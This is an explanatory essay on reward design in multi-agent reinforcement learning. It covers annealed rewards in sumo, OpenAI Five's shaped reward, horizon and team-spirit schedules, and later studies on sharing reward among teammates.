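The results don't support the idea that annealing made the agents vulnerable to adversaries, for example because the early standing reward left them with a brittle way of balancing. Gleave and colleagues attacked only annealed agents, so there is no comparison with agents trained on a constant dense reward or only on wins and losses. The three sumo humanoids had the same reward schedule, yet the adversaries' win rates against them ranged from 45 to 88 percent. The ants' exploration reward also faded over 500 iterations, but adversaries did much worse against them. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because an ant's joint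 positions give the adversary fewer numbers to manipulate, 15 instead of the humanoid's 24, though the bodies also differ in other ways, including how easily they fall.

The same weakness appears in systems that never had a movement reward to fade. *SUB-PLAY* (2024), a paper on such attacks, cites adversaries that beat AlphaGo-style Go programs more than 77 percent of the time but lose to ordinary Go enthusiasts. It attributes the problem to self-play, which cannot guarantee reaching an equilibrium in a finite amount of training. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Retraining the victims helped only temporarily. After Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against its adversary, that adversary's win rate fell to around 10 percent, but new adversaries then won at least as often as the original had, this time by tripping the runner.

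The adversaries trained on a win/loss reward alone, with no bonus for standing. In two of the three humanoid contests, they won without ever learning to stand. This suggests that the exploration reward influenced how the original agents played, by leading them toward upright running and blocking before match results replaced it. This is weak evidence, though, because the adversaries faced a fixed opponent that had already learned to play, so they could get their first wins from its mistakes.

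## What did OpenAI Five reward, and was the shaped reward ever removed?

OpenAI appears never to have removed OpenAI Five's shaped reward. The agents that beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019 were still being trained with rewards for gold, health, towers and many other things besides winning, and the reward weights had hardly changed since the start of the project.

This is surprising, since a permanent dense reward had produced worse agents in sumo. But OpenAI Five's reward differed from the sumo reward in two ways that probably mattered. Most of it was for things a team needs to win, and a team earned points only for doing better than its opponents.

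### The game

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players, each controlling one *hero*. The teams have bases in opposite corners of the map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base, the *ancient*. Three paths called *lanes* connect the bases, and weak computer-controlled soldiers called *creeps* march along them throughout the game. Heroes get stronger by gaining experience, which unlocks abilities, and gold, which buys items. They gain experience when enemy creeps die nearby and earn gold by striking the killing blow, or *last hit*.

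Towers guard the way to the ancient. Each lane has three that the attackers must destroy in order, and two more stand beside the ancient, according to Kollortz's *Open AI 5*, a student report from Heidelberg University.

In OpenAI Five, five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. Scripts handled some of the rest, such as which items to buy.

### What earned points

Berner and colleagues designed the reward once, at the start of the project, using what team members knew about the game. When OpenAI (2018) introduced OpenAI Five that June, it described the reward's components as mostly the numbers that human players watch to see how they are doing. The table gives the final weights, which apply before a setting called team spirit blends each hero's reward with its team's average.

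| Event | Points | Who gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Change in an ancient's health | 5 times the fraction of full health | Every hero |
| Destroying a lane tower | 2.25, 3 or 4.5, rising toward the enemy base | Every hero |
| Destroying a tower beside the ancient, or a shrine | 2.25 | Every hero |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero |
| Unlocking "mega" creeps by destroying the last barracks | 4 | Every hero |
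| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Every hero |
| Losing the courier, a unit that delivers items | −2 | Every hero |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | One hero |
| Spending gold without using the courier | 0.0006 per unit | One hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | One hero |
| Change in health | 2 times the fraction of full health, on a curve | One hero |
| Change in mana, which powers abilities | 0.75 times the fraction of full mana | One hero |
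| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Last hit on a creep | −0.16 | One hero |
| Killing one's own creep to deny it to the enemy | 0.15 | One hero |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | One hero |

Killing an enemy hero carries a penalty of 0.6 points because a kill also brings gold and experience, which earn points of their own. The designers thought the total was too high without a deduction. The killer makes up the penalty with the first 100 units of gold. Last hits carry a deduction for the same reason, which leaves a total of about 0.4 points per creep.

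Health is worth more when a hero has little left. A hero with a fraction $x$ of its full health has a health score of

$$\frac{x + 1 - (1-x)^4}{2},$$

and the reward is twice the change in that score. Losing the first tenth of its health costs a hero 0.10 points, while losing the last tenth costs 0.44. The team set this curve once and never tuned it.

Winning earns only 5 points, the same as gaining the Aegis or about 830 units of gold. Destroying all eleven enemy towers earns each hero a total of 33.75 points.

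A team has to destroy five enemy towers, worth 14.25 points in total, to reach the ancient. Destroying towers therefore brings a team closer to winning, whereas a wrestler can stand up for a whole match without getting any closer to a win. Gold and experience are less directly tied to winning, since a team can be richer and still lose, but they make the heroes better at fighting.

Some of these rewards were too rare at first for agents to learn from. The Aegis carried a large reward, but to get it, a team has to kill Roshan, a powerful monster that stays in one place on the map. Early agents were too weak to kill it, and by the time they were strong enough, they had learned to keep away. Berner and colleagues therefore made the task easier by giving Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, anywhere from zero to full, so that weak teams sometimes killed it.

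According to OpenAI, the version that beat amateur teams in 2018 also had a bug in its reward that gave a large negative reward for reaching level 25. A hero reaches that level late in a game, if at all, which may be why the agents could still play well.

### Subtracting the other team's reward

The training program subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's own reward. If $\rho_i$ is what hero $i$ earns from the table, its adjusted reward is

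$$\rho_i - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{enemies}} \rho_j.$$

The ten adjusted rewards always add up to zero. OpenAI said it adjusted them this way to stop the agents from finding "positive-sum situations", in which both teams collect points by leaving each other alone.

In sumo, the same rule would have reduced the standing bonus to 5 − 5 = 0 for two humanoids that stood without fighting. A wrestler could have gained from the bonus only by staying up while the other fell. In Dota 2, two teams that collect the same amount of gold get no net reward for it. A team gains by collecting gold faster than the enemy or by stopping the enemy from collecting it.

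The subtraction also rewards a team whenever the enemy team loses points. When an enemy hero goes from full health to dead, it loses 2 points for health and 1 for dying. That lowers its team's average by 0.6, so every hero on the other team gains 0.6, which happens to equal the deduction for the kill. The subtraction also means that the winners of a game get +5 and the losers −5, although the table has no entry for losing.

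The subtraction is the most plausible reason that a permanent dense reward did so much less harm here than in sumo. This is an inference, because Berner and colleagues don't report a run without it. The subtraction removes the incentive for peaceful coexistence, but it can't make the reward equivalent to winning, because a team still earns points for being ahead on gold or towers in a game that it goes on to lose.

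### A factor that falls during each game

Heroes grow so much stronger over a game that late play produces far more points than early play. A hero that struggles to kill one creep in the opening can later kill several with a single blow. Berner and colleagues found that, without a correction, learning would concentrate on the late game and neglect the opening. So they multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

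$$0.6^{\,T/10\text{ min}},$$

where $T$ is the time since the game began. The factor is 0.6 after 10 minutes, 0.36 after 20 and about 0.1 after 45.

This factor depends on the game clock, not on how long the agents have been training, so every new game began with the dense reward at full strength throughout training. Within a game, the effect resembles the annealing in the sumo experiments, since the dense reward shrinks while the win keeps its full value. A win is worth the same as 830 units of gold at the start of a game and 8,300 after 45 minutes.

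### No fade over training

Berner and colleagues describe no schedule for lowering the weight of the shaped reward during training. They write that they made only "minor tweaks" to it when new versions of Dota 2 came out, and that their first choice of what to reward "worked fairly well." Their log of major changes to the system leaves out small adjustments to the reward weights, so the exact history isn't public.

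An older copy of the reward weights suggests that the adjustments were small. Kollortz reproduces the list that OpenAI published in June 2018, ten months before the match against the world champions. The entries for gold, experience, health, mana, dying and killing a hero are identical to the final ones. The points for denying a creep fell from 0.2 to 0.15. In the older list, a team got 2.5 points for destroying the ancient and another 2.5 for winning, while the final list has a single reward of 5 points. Kollortz gives the last-hit entry as +0.16 instead of −0.16, which is probably a copying error.

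OpenAI's posts from the period don't mention fading out the shaped reward either. The June 2018 post describes how the team annealed the discount factor and team spirit, and a fading reward would have been natural to mention there. OpenAI (2018), a report on that August's exhibition matches, describes carrying the network's parameters through six major revisions of the system but doesn't mention a new reward. After the victory over the world champions, OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement since the previous summer to eight times more training compute.

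The clearest statement comes from a Reddit question-and-answer session that same week. A user asked whether it would be better to train the bots only on winning and losing. An OpenAI team member, nadipity, replied that OpenAI had tried this in one-against-one games but not with full teams. If so, the agents that had just beaten the champions can't have finished their training on match results alone.

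The team knew about annealing, since Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Ilya Sutskever worked on both the sumo paper and OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues cite the earlier paper as evidence for the power of self-play, but they don't explain why they left the shaped reward in place.

### What changed instead

Four other settings did change on a schedule. The table shows them for OpenAI Five and for Rerun, a second agent that the team trained from scratch in 2019 with the finished version of the system. By the end of its two months of training, Rerun won more than 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

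| Setting | OpenAI Five | Rerun | Start of the change in Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team spirit | 0.3 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 0.8 | Day 13 |
| Horizon | 60 to 840 seconds | 180 to 360 seconds | Day 20 |
| Weight of the entropy bonus | 0.01 to 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.001 | Day 33 |
| Learning rate | Varied between 0.00005 and 0.000001 | 0.00005 to 0.000005 | Day 42 |

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the network. The *entropy bonus* rewards the policy for spreading its probabilities over many actions, which keeps it trying new ones. It is OpenAI Five's closest equivalent to the sumo agents' exploration reward, because it helped the agents explore and was then reduced to a tenth of its initial weight. But it rewarded randomness in general rather than any specific behavior in Dota 2. In tests of early training, a weight of 0.01 worked best. Agents with no bonus learned more slowly, and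 agents with a much larger one acted too randomly to play well.

The team timed these changes by hand, usually when progress seemed to have leveled off, and doesn't claim that the schedules were optimal. Members later used the name "designing skyscrapers" for the kind of search they did when they frantically changed the learning rate just before a tournament in August 2018.

### A longer horizon makes the win count for more

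Of the four settings, the horizon did most to change the balance between the shaped reward and the win. A reward that lies $t$ seconds ahead counts for about $e^{-t/H}$ of its face value, where $H$ is the horizon in seconds. The 5 points for winning are therefore worth very different amounts at different horizons:

| Horizon | Win 1 minute away | Win 10 minutes away | Win 30 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
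| 60 seconds | 1.84 | 0.0002 | practically 0 |
| 180 seconds | 3.58 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |
| 360 seconds | 4.23 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| 840 seconds | 4.66 | 2.45 | 0.59 |

A victory ten minutes away gives the agent practically no direct incentive when the horizon is 60 seconds, but it keeps nearly half its undiscounted value when the horizon is 840 seconds.

A longer horizon also raises the value of distant gold and towers, so the shift toward winning is smaller than this table suggests. Suppose a hero collects 100 more gold a minute than the average enemy and will win the game in ten minutes. Without the game-time factor, lengthening the horizon from 180 seconds to 840 raises the value of its gold lead from 1.7 points to 4.3, and the value of the win from 0.18 points to 2.45. The win goes from about a tenth of the gold lead's value to more than half, but the gold lead is still worth more even at the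 longest horizon.

A longer horizon can even make it profitable to put off a win. Suppose that a team has broken through one lane after 30 minutes and can destroy the ancient at once. Alternatively, it can spend three minutes destroying the six towers in the other two lanes and then finish the game. If the enemy has no chance of recovering, the two plans are worth this much:

| Horizon | Finish now | Destroy six more towers first |
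|---|---|---|
| 180 seconds | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| 840 seconds | 6.1 | 8.3 |

The patient agent would rather take the towers first, because delaying the win by three minutes barely reduces its value. The permanent standing bonus in sumo had a similar effect. In practice, the agent has a reason not to wait, since the enemy could come back, and Berner and colleagues don't report that the agents delayed their wins. OpenAI Five won its two games against the world champions in 38 and 21 minutes, both shorter than an average game.

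Berner and colleagues took an agent that already played well, trained at a horizon of 180 seconds, and continued its training at several horizons, including 180 seconds as a control. They then measured how often the resulting agents beat the original. Longer horizons led to higher win rates, up to the longest they tried, which were between 6 and 12 minutes, but the gains became smaller toward the top of that range.

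*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes that its training method could account for consequences many minutes after an action. That is reasonable, but a longer horizon also gives more weight to winning, the true goal, which may explain some of the improvement. A run that raised the reward for a win above 5 points while keeping the horizon at 180 seconds would have helped separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one.

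Rerun's success also suggests that the last part of the increase may not have mattered. Rerun surpassed OpenAI Five with a horizon of only 360 seconds, and Berner and colleagues list the step from 360 to 840 among the changes that were "ultimately not important." Elsewhere, though, they give the unfinished horizon schedule as one reason to expect that Rerun would have kept improving.

### Five heroes in one lane

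At one stage, the agents habitually walked down a single lane together and fought anyone they met. Berner and colleagues describe this as a local optimum. The group earned more in the short term but gave up the gold and experience available in the other two lanes.

Subtracting the enemy's reward may have made it harder for the agents to stop crowding into a lane. In self-play, both teams would have done this and neglected the rest of the map, so their losses would have canceled out. A hero that went elsewhere to collect gold would have earned more for itself but left its four teammates to fight five opponents.

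The team responded with another hand-made reward. At the start of each training game, the program randomly assigned every hero to one or more lanes, and it penalized the hero for leaving them until a randomly chosen time. The penalty was 0.15 points per second, or 9 points a minute, so a hero that spent 34 seconds in the wrong lane early in the game lost more than it could gain by winning. This is the only part of the reward that OpenAI describes as switching off. Like the game-time factor, it changed within each game, and it remained part of the system.

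Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without lane assignments, found that the assignments provided little benefit, and concluded that the penalty may not have been necessary. It may still have been useful when they introduced it, because the system had changed a great deal by the time of the comparison, and the habit of grouping might no longer have developed even without the penalty. Grouping also wasn't always a mistake. OpenAI lists the "5-hero push", in which the whole team attacks together, among the advanced strategies that the agents learned with more training.

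OpenAI had a similar experience with *creep blocking*, in which a hero stands in front of its own creeps to slow them down so the fighting happens nearer its own tower. The team used a special reward to teach this skill to its one-against-one agent. Later, a team member left a two-against-two agent training during a vacation, and it learned to block creeps without that reward.

### Did the reward show in the style of play?

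Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five's playing style is hard to analyze rigorously and that the shaped reward "likely influenced" it. They did not compare the styles of agents trained on different shaped rewards, so the evidence for this influence is indirect.

Early in training, the agents preferred big group fights to building up resources. They won in under 20 minutes if they got ahead, but if they fell behind they couldn't recover and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. This behavior fits a reward that arrives within seconds of a kill and a short horizon that gives later benefits almost no weight. As training continued, the agents learned to avoid fights and gather resources when they were behind. The horizon grew over the same period, but so did the agents' skill, and either could explain the change.

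The rules also encouraged aggression. Until August 2018, every hero had its own invulnerable courier. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), a post on the agents' two losses to professional players, attributes their "signature high-pressure playstyle" to these couriers. The couriers kept bringing healing items, so wounded heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. The agents could still win quickly after OpenAI switched to the usual single courier per team, beating the professional team Alliance in 17 minutes in February 2019, so the couriers were at most part of the cause.

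The early agents would give up gold from creeps to gather and attack towers. OpenAI's 2018 post treats this as a sign of long-term planning, with the agents sacrificing short-term reward for control of the map. A simpler explanation is that towers brought a large reward of their own. In the reward table, even the outermost tower in a lane gives each of the five heroes as many points as 375 gold, so an agent that cared only about the next minute or two could make the same choice.

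Other habits are harder to trace to the reward table. A unit of gold earns the same points whichever hero collects it. In 2018 the agents gave unusually large amounts of early gold to support heroes, which human teams usually prioritize last. Later they began to concentrate resources on their strongest heroes, as people do. The reward for gold hadn't changed, so the agents must have learned that gold led to more kills, towers and wins when certain heroes had it.

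The agents also learned to make moves that reduced their reward at first. In the Reddit session, nadipity's colleague FakePsyho said the biggest surprise was how easily the agents learned some supposedly difficult skills. The best example was moving heroes between areas of the map early in the game, which immediately lowers the agents' reward.

The final agents differed from human players most clearly in how they played badly wounded heroes. People tend to be cautious when their hero is low on health, and OpenAI Five's reward encouraged caution too, because the last bit of health was worth the most points and dying carried a further penalty. Yet Berner and colleagues describe the agents as very good at judging when an attack with a wounded hero was worth the risk.

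## What did raising team spirit do to OpenAI Five?

Raising team spirit made each hero's reward depend less on its own gold and kills and more on its teammates'. In OpenAI's tests, low and middle values of team spirit sped up early training. OpenAI believed that fully shared rewards would be best for skilled agents but reported no test of this, so the effect on the finished agents is mostly unknown.

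### The same points, divided differently

Suppose hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ points from the reward table, and the average for its team of five is $\bar\rho$. Berner and colleagues give the hero's final reward as

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho,$$

where $\tau$ is team spirit. At 0, each hero keeps exactly what it earns. At 1, all five heroes get the team's average.

At any team spirit setting, the five final rewards add up to the same total as the five original ones. Raising team spirit therefore moves the agents from individual reward to team reward while keeping the reward dense. The sumo schedule phased out the standing bonus until only the match result counted, whereas a Dota 2 team with a team spirit of 1 still gets points for every unit of gold. Sharing points within a team also leaves the team's average unchanged, so the enemy average that the training program subtracts stays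 the same.

Sharing can still change what a hero should do. Suppose that act X earns a hero 1 point and its teammates nothing, as when it stays behind to collect gold. Act Y earns the hero 0.5 points and its teammates 1.5 points in total, as when it joins a fight. The hero's final reward for each act is:

| Team spirit | Act X | Act Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
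| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Act Y gives the team twice as much reward as act X. But the hero's own reward is $1-0.8\tau$ for X and $0.5-0.1\tau$ for Y, where $\tau$ is team spirit, so Y is better for the hero only when $\tau$ is above about 0.71. At OpenAI Five's starting value of 0.3 the hero should choose X, and at 0.8 it should choose Y.

Even at a team spirit of 0.8, a hero's interests partly conflict with its team's. The hero's own points have a weight of 0.36 in its reward and each teammate's points have a weight of 0.16, so its reward rises if it gains 1 point while its teammates lose 2 in total. At 0.3, its reward rises even if they lose 12. The weights are equal only at a team spirit of 1.

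Raising team spirit also makes towers and wins worth more to a hero relative to its own gold. An outer tower earns a hero as many points as 375 units of its own gold with no sharing, but 1,875 units with full sharing, because four fifths of the points for gold then go to its teammates. The relative values don't change for the team as a whole. If all five heroes collect 375 units each, each gets as many points as it would for the tower, whatever the team spirit setting.

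### Why the team started low

Sharing rewards among heroes makes each hero's training signal noisier. If a hero walks into a trap just as a teammate kills an enemy across the map, the first hero shares the reward for the kill, and the update may reinforce walking into the trap. According to Berner and colleagues, a low team spirit reduces this problem early in training, when each hero is still learning how to move and fight.

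A rough calculation shows how quickly the noise grows. Suppose the five heroes' points vary independently and by equal amounts.

| Team spirit | Weight on own points | Weight on each teammate's points | Share of variance from teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% |

At a team spirit of 0.3, nearly all the variation in a hero's reward comes from its own points, while at 1, four fifths of it comes from its teammates' points. These shares are only a guide, because teammates' points often rise and fall together in real games. The total variance falls as team spirit rises, but that doesn't help, because the training program rescales rewards by their standard deviation. PPO's estimate of the expected return removes some of the noise, because it accounts for what teammates are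 expected to earn.

The remaining noise averages out over enough games, because a teammate's lucky kills coincide with a hero's good moves about as often as with its bad ones. Sharing rewards fully therefore mainly requires more data, and OpenAI Five had plenty, with one to three million time steps in each batch.

A low team spirit reduces the noise by changing what the agent is trained to do, since a hero can then earn reward for actions that hurt its team. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, analyze a way to avoid that trade-off in teams of language models, where several agents answer a question and a router selects one answer. They prove that giving every agent the shared reward leads to the right update on average, but adds noise from the other agents' answers. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on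 the agent's own answer keeps the average update the same and can lower the noise.

This was tested on grade-school math problems with small Llama models. With nine agents, a signal of this kind led to faster learning than the shared reward and still worked at twice the learning rate, but training showed no clear difference with three agents. A Dota 2 team has five heroes, which falls between those two sizes, so the results don't settle whether OpenAI could have used full sharing from the start with a better baseline.

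Ben-Gal and Tong also show a problem with rewarding only the selected agent. If two agents both have the correct answer and the router picks the first one 80 percent of the time, the first agent earns 0.8 on average, although the team would have done just as well without it. Last hits in Dota 2 have the same problem, because one hero gets the gold even if a teammate next to it would have killed the creep a moment later. Without reward sharing, the two heroes have a reason to compete for the creep, whereas full sharing makes the reward for the gold the same whichever of them gets it.

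### The early-training test

Berner and colleagues trained agents at several fixed values of team spirit and compared how quickly they reached given TrueSkill ratings. Below a rating of 125, which is somewhat better than the hand-scripted bot, the purely self-interested agent (team spirit 0) learned fastest. The agents at 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and the agent at 0.5 was the fastest to reach 150 and 175.

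The result supports starting with low team spirit and suggests that the best value rises with skill. It is weak evidence about the final value, because OpenAI Five was rated 254 when it beat the world champions and no rating in this comparison exceeded 175. The test also compared constant settings, so it can't show whether raising team spirit during training helps an agent. Four identical baseline runs differed by about 2 rating points, and the team lacked the resources to repeat every experiment, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

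Berner and colleagues hypothesize that a team spirit of 1.0 is best later in training because it optimizes "the actual reward signal of interest." This is plausible because the heroes win or lose together, although the signal at 1.0 is the team's average shaped reward, which isn't the same as winning. The hypothesis also assumes that the extra noise is tolerable by then.

If anything, the test suggests that the team could have raised team spirit sooner. The later agent, Rerun, stayed at 0.3 until it reached a rating of 210, although 0.5 had already been faster at 150 in the test. The test runs apparently used much smaller batches than Rerun, as OpenAI's other small-scale tests did. Larger batches average out more of the noise, so a high team spirit should slow learning less.

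### Rerun stopped at 0.8

OpenAI trained Rerun to compare starting over with *surgery*, its method of keeping the same network through major changes to the game and the training system. OpenAI Five had gone through more than twenty such changes.

Rerun's team spirit rose from 0.3 to 0.8 over a day or two, starting on the thirteenth day. The plan was to raise it to 1.0, as with OpenAI Five, but the team ended the experiment once Rerun was winning more than 98 percent of its games against the older agent.

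Rerun, which had reached a team spirit of only 0.8, beat OpenAI Five, which had reached 1.0. This doesn't show that 0.8 is enough, because the agents differed in many other ways. OpenAI Five had spent months learning older versions of the game and had gone through many experimental changes to its settings. Berner and colleagues say it leveled off at a lower skill than an agent trained from scratch could reach, and they leave the effect of surgery on final performance to future research. Rerun also had a shorter horizon and a different learning-rate schedule. Raising its team spirit to 1.0 might have made it stronger or weaker.

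Rerun's rating rose from 210 when the team spirit increase began to 232 a week later, but it had been rising before that too, so this gain doesn't isolate the effect either. A proper test would have required copying Rerun on day 13 and training the copies with different final values of team spirit, with one copy kept at 0.3.

OpenAI's June 2018 announcement gives a different schedule, with team spirit rising from 0 to 1. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the announcement describes an earlier version of OpenAI Five. The training run for the agent that beat the champions began five days after the announcement.

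### Two accidents

Two unplanned episodes provide further clues about team spirit and the shaped reward, though neither was a controlled test of the setting.

For a short time, the team varied team spirit at random, choosing one of four values for each training game. The network received each value as an *embedding*, a set of 128 learned numbers. The team soon stopped varying team spirit, but its surgery tools couldn't easily remove parts of a network. It therefore left the embedding in place and always used the same one of the four sets, so the numbers no longer carried any information about the game.

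Much later, a team member investigating a failed surgery set those 128 numbers to zero. The changed agent won about 55 percent of its games against the unchanged one, while its shaped reward stayed about the same. When the team moved the numbers in random directions instead, the agent always got worse.

Berner and colleagues believe that training missed this improvement because the shaped reward hardly changed, though they don't know why zero in particular helped. Their explanation is consistent with the size of the rewards. With 5 points for a win and −5 for a loss, raising the chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent adds only half a point of expected reward, about as much as 83 units of gold at the start of a game. A small loss in other rewards could cancel that out. This suggests that two agents can earn similar shaped rewards and still differ in how often they win. It doesn't show that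 team spirit made the agent weaker, since the embedding had stopped representing the setting long before.

The second episode involved Divine Rapier, a valuable item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, where any hero, friend or enemy, can pick it up. As Rerun's agents began to use it, their reward and their rating fell. When the team repeated the experiment with the item banned, the rating kept rising. The original OpenAI Five had received the item in November 2018, five months into its training, without a similar decline.

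Berner and colleagues suggest that it made a difference that the item was added when OpenAI Five's team spirit was already at 1. They hypothesize that an item that changes hands so easily makes rewards more variable, so the network can't learn to predict them reliably.

OpenAI doesn't explain how a high team spirit would help, but one plausible explanation is that it makes rewards depend less on which teammate holds an item. If a hero drops an item and a teammate picks it up, the first hero's future rewards fall and the teammate's rise. With full sharing, both receive the team average, so the change matters less to each of them. Sharing would then reduce this kind of noise, even though it adds noise from teammates' unrelated actions. It would help less when an enemy picks the item up, since that hurts the whole team.

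Experience could also explain the difference. OpenAI Five was already a strong player when it got the item, and may have been better at not dying while carrying it. Adding the item to Rerun only after its team spirit had reached 1 would have helped separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such run.

### Where the teamwork came from

Human observers saw a great deal of cooperation. OpenAI reported at the time that the professional commentator Blitz, who played against the agents in June 2018, compared them to "five selfless players that know a good general strategy." The team spirit of this version had risen from 0 to 1, which may explain the cooperation, but OpenAI published no comparison with an equally skilled team at a lower team spirit.

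Irpan (2018), writing on a personal blog just after the announcement, at first found it striking that a single number was enough to produce teamwork between heroes that could not send each other messages. Irpan then reasoned that the cooperation was less surprising because each hero's network receives its teammates' positions, health, mana and recently used abilities, which is usually enough to work out what they have just done.

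In the final system, the five copies of the network received nearly identical observations, and part of the network pooled information across them. Shared information lets heroes coordinate, and team spirit determines how much each one gains from it, so both probably contributed to their teamwork.

A smaller experiment shows more directly that how reward is divided between teammates can change what an agent learns. *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games* (2019) describes a two-against-two sports game in which one learning agent played alongside a scripted teammate. The agent learned neither offense nor defense when it got 0.8 points each time its team gained the puck and lost 0.8 each time its team lost it. It became an offensive player when only its own gains and losses of the puck counted. When the researchers then added a penalty for the teammate's losses, but no reward for the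 teammate's gains, it became a defensive player.

### Later tests of shared reward

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) later trained agents with five degrees of reward sharing in nine *social dilemmas*, games in which each agent can gain by acting selfishly but all do better if they cooperate. They measured sharing by how much a teammate's point counted relative to the agent's own, from 0 for individual reward to 1 for a common reward. On this scale, OpenAI Five started at about 0.08 and Rerun ended at 0.44.

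The table shows the average return in four of the games.

| Game | Individual | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Clean Up, seven agents collect apples that grow only if some of them spend time cleaning a river. The agents earned nothing with individual reward. They did best at 0.5, equivalent here to a team spirit of about 0.88, and earned a little more than half as much with a common reward. Guo and colleagues see the lower result as consistent with the credit assignment problem, which a common reward makes worse. A common reward also lets an agent benefit from its teammates' work without doing any. The result at 0.5 varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 340,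 but its lead over the common reward was larger than that.

Gift Refinement gave the opposite result. Its agents can triple the value of their tokens by giving them to others. They needed a common reward to do well, because any individual incentive made keeping the tokens more attractive. Individual reward was the worst choice in all nine games, and a common reward was the best in five.

These results suggest that the final values of both Dota 2 schedules are reasonable, but they don't show which is better. The best mixture depends on how strongly a game encourages selfish play and how hard it is to trace results to actions. The mixtures in these experiments also stayed constant throughout training.

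Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, used a procedure closer to OpenAI's. They first trained agents on individual reward, then had each agent share more of its reward with the others in each successive stage of 18 million steps. They wanted to find the point at which selfish agents start to cooperate. They made the change gradual partly to keep the agents from forgetting what they had learned. They also mention the risk that a team reward produces "lazy" agents.

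In one game with seven agents, total reward averaged 208 when each agent kept 46 percent of its own reward, and 295 when it kept 33 percent. At 29 percent the total jumped to 540, and it stayed above 500 at 25 and 22 percent. The jump came between team spirit values of about 0.78 and 0.82. Cooperation thus emerged over a narrow range instead of growing steadily with sharing, much as the hero in the earlier example switches from X to Y at 0.71. This range is close to Rerun's final value only by coincidence, since the threshold depends on the game's payoffs.

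A level of team spirit that suits OpenAI's training program may not suit another, because the learning method may also matter. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) compares independent methods, in which each agent learns on its own, with centralized methods, which use information from all agents during training. The centralized methods did better with private reward, while the independent methods led in some games with a calibrated mixture of private and shared reward. The ranking changed again with a fully cooperative reward.

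Developers of language-model teams also have to choose how much reward the agents share, and several keep that share fixed throughout training. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) adds an individual reward to a team reward with a constant weight. In its simplest version, the individual reward depends only on whether the agent's output has a valid format. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective reward with no individual credit, leaving the agents to learn their own roles. It also cites earlier work in which PPO agents with shared parameters, trained only on a team reward, matched more elaborate methods of assigning credit on StarCraft benchmarks. OpenAI Five also used PPO with shared parameters, so sharing rewards fully from the start might have worked, if more slowly.

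A team reward doesn't have to be an average. *s$^3$* (2026) rewards a group of language models if at least one of them reaches the correct final answer, minus a small penalty for the amount of text they write. According to the paper, averaging would reward each agent for its own correct answer, which would encourage the agents to solve the problem separately and then argue their way to a consensus. Even at a team spirit of 1, much of OpenAI Five's reward was an average of this kind, because it added up the gold, experience and health of five individual heroes. Only entries such as towers and the win rewarded something the team had achieved together.

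## Can match results decide when the dense reward fades?

Designers have let match results control the dense reward in two ways. One is to train many agents with different reward weights and copy the ones that win. The other is to use a formula that lowers the dense reward's weight as an agent's results improve. Both produced strong players, but designers never compared either one with a carefully tuned schedule, and they used the formula only against scripted opponents.

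With a fixed timetable like the one in sumo, researchers have to guess in advance when the agent will stop needing the dense reward. If the fade ends too early, the agent still can't earn the match reward, and if it ends too late, the agent spends much of its training pursuing something other than winning. The benefit of the dense reward also changes during training. In the war game of Straka and colleagues, agents with a shaped reward led by 150 Elo points after 24 hours but by only 90 after 48.

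### Evolving the reward in Capture the Flag

The soccer agents described below use evolving reward weights, a technique from an earlier DeepMind project. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes that project, in which agents played Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other team's flag back to its own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can also *tag* opponents, which sends them back to their base after a delay.

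The game gives points for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Each of the 30 agents had its own weights for 13 such events, which determined how much reward it got for each one. Reinforcement learning continually adjusted each agent's policy to earn more of its own weighted reward. A slower process, *population-based training*, replaced weak agents with copies of stronger ones and made small random changes to the reward weights the copies inherited. An agent whose weights led it to collect points without winning would eventually be replaced.

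In sumo, the match result gradually replaced the dense reward, but in Capture the Flag, each agent's formal objective contains only the weighted game events, and winning determines which sets of weights are kept.

The reward weights changed over 450,000 games. Early on, the agents got a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty when the opposing team captured a flag both doubled. The agents also defended their home base more often late in training, which fits the larger penalty.

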